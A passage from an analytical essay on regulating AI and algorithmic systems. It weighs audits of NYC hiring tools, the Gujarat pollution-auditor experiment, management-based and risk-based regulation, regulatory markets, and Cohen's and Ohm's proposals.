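Other employers probably did break the law, some of them deliberately. Publishing an unfavourable audit could provide evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year for ignoring the law and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. A company with bad results might therefore reasonably prefer risking a fine to publishing them.

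That risk was small because the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, and applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT contractor's guide, reports that the department received two complaints in two years. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same companies.

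Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

In Cohen's fourth step, a regulator accepts certified procedures as compliance. The New York department's main failure was more basic, since it often didn't notice missing paperwork.

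### What the published audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest recent study of these audits. It covers every audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Several of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, but they published their data and code so others can check the results.

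Even the employers that published audits often left out required information. The law requires the date the employer first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that had stopped using its tool would not have needed one.

The auditors reported some unfavourable results. Their main statistic is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio fell below 0.8, the threshold regulators use as a rule of thumb. This can be consistent with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%.

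Missing data make the ratios much less informative. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If a tool selected *s* of *n* known applicants in a group, and *x* applicants had not stated their group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

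In the earlier example, a tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.83. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 25 out of 150 and the ratio would fall to 0.56. If it shortlisted them all, the ratio would be 1.67. In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumption, which the researchers consider unlikely. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

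Some audits provided almost no information about the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data if there isn't enough data from real hiring, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

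Vendors and auditors still made broad claims about these results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but its public summary did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. These cases support Cohen's point that an audit can make a practice look acceptable, though they don't show whether applicants or judges believed the claims.

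### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides evidence that managerial duties can work. It examines 14 US states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. These laws, among the most purely managerial forms of regulation, required each plant to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk.

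Because other states had no such laws, Bennear could compare changes in plants' records with and without them. Plants under the planning laws reduced their reported toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. This difference suggests that at least some plants acted on the plans they were required to make. Some managers may have discovered during the review that they were wasting chemicals they had paid for.

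The comparison is not an experiment, because states chose whether to adopt the laws. Those that did may have been putting other pressure on polluters at the same time.

The data also come from the plants, which report their releases, often as estimates, to a federal inventory. A plant need not report a chemical if it uses less than a set amount, so it can drop out of the records while still polluting. Measuring releases by weight hides a switch to a smaller quantity of a more toxic chemical. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on similar programmes, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Better monitoring could therefore make a plant look dirtier when only its record-keeping had changed.

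### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers independently measured pollution from industrial plants. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire certified auditors, who took readings three times a year and reported to the state's pollution board. Auditors had to have technical qualifications, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports, but the plants chose and paid them. A typical audit sold for about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000.

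*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the board to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, they assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the engineers' results. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

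Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that chose their own auditors. The table shows results for particulates, a common air pollutant. Honestly reported readings should not cluster just below the legal limit.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditors | 73% | 19% |
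| Plants with assigned auditors | 39% | 14% |

At plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of particulate readings were above the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, about 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them. The researchers therefore attribute the change to the new incentives rather than to better auditors.

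The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the average effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

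Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, because the board was much more likely to take severe action against them. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the board threatened closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. More truthful audits therefore put the worst polluters at risk of severe action but still gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to change.

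The trial could not show which part of the package mattered most, although reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. It also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Gujarat nevertheless adopted some of the reforms. The board approved changes in 2012 and implemented them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that now assigns auditors at random, so that neither they nor officials can choose who audits which plant.

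The trial supports Cohen's critique by confirming that audits can fail badly when firms choose and pay their auditors, even when rules require professional qualifications and rotation. It also supports her call for public control over auditors. But the false reports occurred despite exact numerical limits, so a specific public standard, her main remedy for vague duties, did not prevent them.

Officials at the Gujarat board thought the audits were useless and reviewed most of them only as a formality. This also differs from what legal endogeneity would predict, because the officials did not treat the paperwork as evidence of clean water. Companies even asked a court to scrap the audits because the board did nothing with them.

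Defenders of private auditing can also cite the trial. The state got much more accurate reports from the same firms by changing who hired them and checking some of their work, without replacing them with its own inspectors. The researchers put the gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative.

### From factories to software

The clearest finding from the interviews, counts, statistics and experiment is that companies' documents are unreliable when nobody independent checks them against what happened. The studies also provide evidence against the strongest version of Cohen's argument, because some firms under managerial duties changed their conduct. Toxic releases fell faster in states with planning laws, and some New York employers stopped using their hiring tools.

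The incentives found in Gujarat should carry over to software fairly well, because an auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient whether the client makes dye or software that ranks CVs. New York could assign auditors to employers, pay them from a common fund and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the results. Recalculating a selection rate from stored records would probably be cheaper than sending engineers to sample chimney emissions.

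Access would be harder because Local Law 144 regulates employers, while vendors usually hold the data and run the models. An employer and its auditor may both be unable to see what an audit requires. Software also changes between versions, and two employers can set different cut-off scores for the same tool, so a repeat check would have to cover the same version, settings and applicants as the original audit. Assigning a new auditor every year might also waste effort on complicated systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

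Accurate audit reports alone might not change much in New York. Gujarat had legal pollution limits and a board that sometimes shut plants down, whereas Local Law 144 lets employers keep using a tool whatever the audit finds. Other discrimination laws still apply, but someone has to bring a case to enforce them.

Measurement is the biggest obstacle to auditing many of the harms that Cohen writes about. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a consent screen manipulates people, whereas two engineers testing the same wastewater can compare their numbers. A regulator would first have to specify what the auditors should measure.

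## The defence of risk-based regulation and Cohen's alternative

Regulators often have to act before anyone can say exactly what they should measure. Coglianese and Lazer, a law professor and a political scientist, think a government can reasonably require each firm to write its own plan in that situation. Cohen wants public officials to write specific requirements early, then test and revise them. Both sides want rules that can change, but they disagree mainly about who should revise them.

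### When a regulator cannot write one rule

Coglianese and Lazer compare management-based regulation with two older methods. A regulator can dictate the technology, such as a particular filter on every chimney, which works if the plants are similar. Or it can limit the result, such as the amount of smoke, which works if inspectors can measure smoke easily. They recommend management-based regulation, or mandatory planning, where firms differ widely and outcomes are hard to monitor. Food processing meets both conditions, because juice and canned fish become contaminated in different ways and an inspector can't test every container.

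Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged in 2001 that management-based regulation "shifts the locus of policy discretion" from the regulator to the firm, which Cohen objects to, and that it is unclear what counts as "good management". Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubt that the results are reliable enough for such strategies to become the "mainstay" of environmental protection.

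None of these writers answers Cohen by name. Coglianese and Lazer published more than a decade before she took up the subject. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the idea to AI and responds to the general worry about empty paperwork, but doesn't cite her. Cohen and her co-authors cite Coglianese and accept his view that performance targets work badly when firms and their activities vary a lot.

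Coglianese and Crum compare a fixed rule to a roadside guardrail, and required risk management to a dog's leash, which allows some movement but needs a person holding it. They say AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for regulators to mark out safe paths in advance. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, would not stop a model from learning to discriminate through postcodes. The ban could also stop the developer of a CV-ranking tool from checking for this discrimination.

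Coglianese and Crum also discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. They suggest that an outside review of Uber's plan might have led to more testing at night. This is speculation, though federal investigators did list Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing causes.

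Coglianese and Crum concede that without continuing oversight, firms may simply "go through the motions". They therefore want regulators or third parties to audit firms' plans. For systems with a bad record, they would tighten the requirements, if necessary by requiring firms to get their plans approved. But they do not say who should choose and pay the auditors, which is a serious gap given how much those arrangements mattered in the Gujarat trial.

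Their reasoning also covers fewer AI systems than the title suggests. They accept that regulators could set performance tests for AI with a narrow, well-defined task, such as a car's braking system. A hiring tool comes fairly close, since a regulator could itself cap the gap between men's and women's selection rates. Measuring the gap would not show whether the tool picked the best candidates, and a vendor would still have to look for other faults. Letting firms choose their own thresholds is easier to defend for a general chatbot, which people use for thousands of tasks.

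Another difficulty with using planning duties where outcomes are hard to monitor is that it is hard to tell whether the plans work. The precedents that Coglianese and Crum cite come from fields where researchers could count relevant outcomes. Bennear used data on reported toxic releases, and a study of safety plans for juice processors used cases of foodborne illness. No similar count exists for manipulative design or invasive profiling.

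### Proportionality and scarce inspectors

The EU AI Act's recitals defend its risk-based approach as proportionate, because the rules vary with "the intensity and scope of the risks". When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, which would spare most developers the heaviest duties. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supports the principle but argues that the Act applies it poorly, because it sorts systems into broad categories without properly weighing their risks against their benefits.

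Sorting by risk also helps an authority with few staff. Philip Hampton's 2005 review of business inspections for the UK Treasury recommended concentrating on the riskiest businesses for this reason. Suppose an authority can test 50 of the 1,000 AI products on the market each year. If it tests them all in turn, it will reach each one every 20 years, but if it tests only the riskiest 100, it can reach each of those every two years.

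This is a good argument for setting priorities, but it doesn't rebut Cohen's critique, because she would set priorities too. She and her co-authors would put permanent supervisors in the most important platforms and apply stricter rules to larger systems. Her objection is that if the authority only reads the developers' files on the 100 products it picks, it saves staff time but learns little about the products.

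### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, thinks governments lack the expertise to regulate AI directly and that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose a third option in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for delivery drones, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each drone company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. A private regulator whose clients caused too many accidents would lose its licence.

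Hadfield and Clark argue against both detailed government rules and self-regulation, and do not discuss Cohen's critique. But their proposal addresses one of her concerns, because a company could not satisfy the government just by having the right documents.

The obvious danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies set a bad precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. US law officially recognised the agencies but barred the securities regulator from controlling the substance of their ratings. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would judge private regulators by their results, which is an improvement only if it can measure those results.

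The government might be able to judge private regulators of drones by their clients' accident rates. A single company may have too few accidents to judge, but a regulator with 50 clients would cover enough flights for a meaningful rate. The government would have no reliable rate for rare catastrophes or for harms that people never notice. Regulatory markets are therefore weakest where Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation is most useful.

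### Delegating and deputising

In her Knight Institute essay, Cohen distinguishes "delegating authority to entities that are also self-interested actors" from deputising them to oversee others on the public's behalf. A company that hires an auditor to confirm that it followed its own policy is exercising delegated authority. An auditor becomes something like a deputy if a public agency assigns the job, sets the test and can punish careless work.

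Organisations other than auditors can also act as deputies. Cohen suggests requiring large platforms to enforce public standards against the smaller app developers that depend on them, since the platforms control access and profit from it. However, platforms might use this power against their competitors. A public standard would limit this abuse only if developers could appeal to someone outside the platform.

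| | Management-based regulation | Regulatory markets | Cohen's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The firm, under general duties | Government sets outcomes, and private regulators choose methods | A public agency, which revises them regularly |
| Who picks the outside checker | Often the firm | The firm, from a licensed list | An agency, at random |
| What the government examines | Plans and records | Results among each regulator's clients | Working systems, records and auditors |
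| Main precedents | Food safety and toxic chemical plans | Oversight of lawyers' regulators in England and Wales | Drug approval, aircraft certification, bank supervision and product recalls |

### What Cohen and her co-authors would build

Three papers from Georgetown set out the alternative. In a 2024 paper on monitoring, Cohen and colleagues argue that regulators should be able to send test inputs to a company's system and observe the outputs, and to demand code, training data and records of past experiments when that isn't enough. For the most sensitive systems, such as voting machines, a company might have to preserve everything needed to reproduce the result, though Cohen and colleagues accept that this could be very expensive. Regulators could also order a company to run an experiment on its own product, for example to find out whether a screen design misleads people.

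Companies would have to let these tests run without interference. Uber once used data analysis to identify and reject ride requests from city transport officials, so an inspector posing as an ordinary user may not see what ordinary users see.

A new federal board would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and suspend those who broke the rules. Its model is the board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to oversee the auditors of public companies. Those companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the precedent supports inspecting auditors but not assigning them at random. The Gujarat trial provides better evidence for random assignment.

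In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) propose letting agencies issue design requirements sooner and adjust them later. They cite a government study of 16 US rules that took about four years on average to make, and almost 14 in the slowest case. Under their proposal, an agency might limit how many steps it takes to cancel a subscription, or how often users can repost a message, then change the limit after seeing its effects.

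A "policy sandbox" would let agencies try such rules. Existing regulatory sandboxes usually relax the law for companies that want to test a product. Cohen and colleagues would use theirs to test additional supervision, but only if Congress had authorised it. Agencies need explicit permission because a federal appeals court in 2020 struck down the Securities and Exchange Commission's plan to test different stock exchange fees.

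In their 2025 paper, Cohen and colleagues also call for continuous adversarial testing, in which government experts and approved outside researchers try to make a system fail before its launch and after major changes. They cite ARIA, a NIST programme, as a useful model. Unlike NIST's voluntary risk framework, ARIA uses adversarial and field tests to examine how AI systems behave. Developers choose whether to submit their systems to ARIA, but Cohen and colleagues would make testing compulsory.

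They would require a licence for some systems, possibly including large language models, and suggest different licences for different kinds of system. Their precedents are medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which all need approval before use. These precedents fit some AI products better than others. A drug company applies to sell a medicine for a stated disease and tests it on people who have that disease. A language model has no comparable list of uses, which is the problem Coglianese and Crum raise. Having different licences helps with recommendation feeds and hiring tools, but it doesn't settle what tests a language model would have to pass.

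In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues turned to enforcement and proposed giving agencies clear power to order the redesign of a harmful product, on the model of product recalls. The company would first propose its own remedy. The agency could reject it and, if no acceptable plan followed, take the product off the market. The company would still write the first draft, as it does under management-based regulation, but an official would have to approve it, after a specific harm had come to light.

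The 2026 paper also proposes making executives in designated industries, such as social media and AI chatbots, personally liable for their companies' violations, even those they didn't know about. US food and drug law already allows similar liability for officers who had the authority to prevent a violation. Other managers would be liable only if they knew that a feature posed a serious risk and helped build it anyway.

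### Cohen's system by her own standard

This system would produce a great deal of paperwork. Companies would have to chart how work moves between teams, register experiments on users, file statements of managers' responsibilities and certify staff in important jobs. They would also keep "diff maps", records of how each policy became computer code. Cohen's critique applies to any of these documents that officials start accepting as proof that a product is safe.

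The authors' main safeguard is to use the records as evidence for investigators. When an agency brings charges, it would use the company's latest diff map to trace who made the harmful decision. A map showing that engineers ignored the consent policy would help the agency's case, but a neat map would not excuse a product that broke the law. This sound distinction separates diff maps from the certificates Cohen criticises.

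Their specific answer to checkbox compliance is to penalise incomplete or inaccurate maps, which is less convincing on its own. A company's lawyers could write a map that is accurate but uninformative. Someone at the agency would have to compare the map with the company's code and its employees' messages, and the penalty will deter few companies if that rarely happens.

One of their proposals seems likely to recreate the problem. Companies would have to give employees a formal way to object, and a manager accused of helping to cause harm could use a timely, thorough objection as a defence. This would protect people who tried to stop a bad decision, but it would also give every cautious manager a reason to file objections routinely and then build the product anyway. The Supreme Court's 1998 harassment defence gave employers a similar reason to set up complaint procedures. To prevent routine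 objections from working as a defence, courts would have to ask what the manager did after objecting, which the proposal doesn't require.

Since the 2008 crisis, British financial firms have had to state what each senior manager is responsible for. Cohen and colleagues borrow the idea but report that regulators have punished few individuals, imposed small fines and acted slowly. They conclude that stating who is responsible is not enough, and propose personal fines and bans from working in an industry. But British regulators can already fine and ban managers. Getting an agency to use such powers is harder, and the authors rely on competing enforcers and a new office that would report neglected cases to Congress to achieve it.

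They also admit that licensing can be very slow. They would give agencies the money and technical staff to monitor systems in real time, make companies report new risks, and accept some delay where the danger is high. More staff would help, but testing also takes time. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard new drug about ten months after accepting the application, and the clinical trials before that take years. An AI developer may release several models in ten months. Requiring a licence for each version would therefore delay releases or become a quick formality, unless the agency licensed the developer and tested only selected versions.

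A licence may also make a product look safer than it is. The 2025 paper warns that adversarial testing must not become a "seal of approval", but it is hard to see how a licence would not be one. Regular retesting would make the licence more trustworthy, but it could still overstate the product's safety.

All of this depends on agencies that the authors describe as depleted. They cite a long-standing shortage of money and report that the second Trump administration has "essentially dismantled" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the source of some of their best examples. They acknowledge that their plans require rebuilding it first. But the comparison with management-based regulation is uneven, because Cohen judges existing law by how underfunded agencies apply it, while her alternative assumes agencies with money and experts. Well-funded inspectors would also improve the AI Act's planning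 duties.

### When compliance paperwork costs almost nothing

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who co-wrote all three papers, makes a separate argument that affects both designs. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), he predicts that AI will make compliance work so cheap that lawmakers can treat its cost as roughly zero. He means the cost of reading the rules, assessing risks and writing reports, not the cost of changing a product or giving up a profitable practice.

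Ohm reasons that compliance is mostly a simpler kind of legal work, which language models already speed up. He goes through the AI Act's duties and finds that models can do at least part of each one, including technical documentation, summaries of training data and staff training materials. Models have become much more capable since he wrote. Ohm also expects people to keep doing some of the work, such as board reviews or user consultations, and he thinks vague rules will resist automation.

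He also cites a German copyright case that a photographer brought over a dataset of links to images. The Hamburg court suggested that a website's ordinary written terms could count as a "machine readable" ban on copying, because language models can now read them. This remark did not decide the case, because the court rejected the photographer's claim under an exception for scientific research.

If Ohm is right, companies can no longer object to a law simply because it requires many documents, and small firms lose much of their case for exemptions. This helps defenders of the AI Act, whose critics often complain about its paperwork. It helps Cohen less, because her main proposals would make companies redesign products, and the cost of redesign would remain. The 2026 paper also says that accurate diff maps will often be "complicated and expensive", which seems to conflict with Ohm's prediction.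 Both claims can be true if tracing decisions means interviewing people, but a model with access to a company's code and messages could probably do much of the tracing.

Ohm writes about cost but does not discuss how making documents cheaper to produce affects their value as evidence. A detailed risk assessment used to suggest that someone had spent time on the problem. Suppose a careful company could produce a convincing assessment for $20,000, because it had already done the tests, while a careless company would have to spend $60,000 to invent one. If a convincing assessment was worth $40,000 to either company, only the careful one would produce it. If AI cuts both costs to $1,000, both companies will submit convincing assessments, and the regulator will learn almost nothing from them about which company took care.

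Making paperwork easier to produce may also remove the main benefit of management-based regulation. A plant manager may spot waste while writing a plan for toxic chemicals, but may notice nothing if a model writes it. The active human oversight that Coglianese and Crum insist on therefore becomes more important as the documents get easier to produce, and also harder for an inspector to verify from the documents alone.

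Cohen's diff maps face the same risk, since a model could write a plausible map that leaves out the decision that mattered. But AI can also make checking easier. A regulator with access to a hiring tool could have a model write thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex, then compare the tool's scores. That test would work even if the vendor's risk assessment were made up, as long as the law gave the regulator access to the version that employers use.
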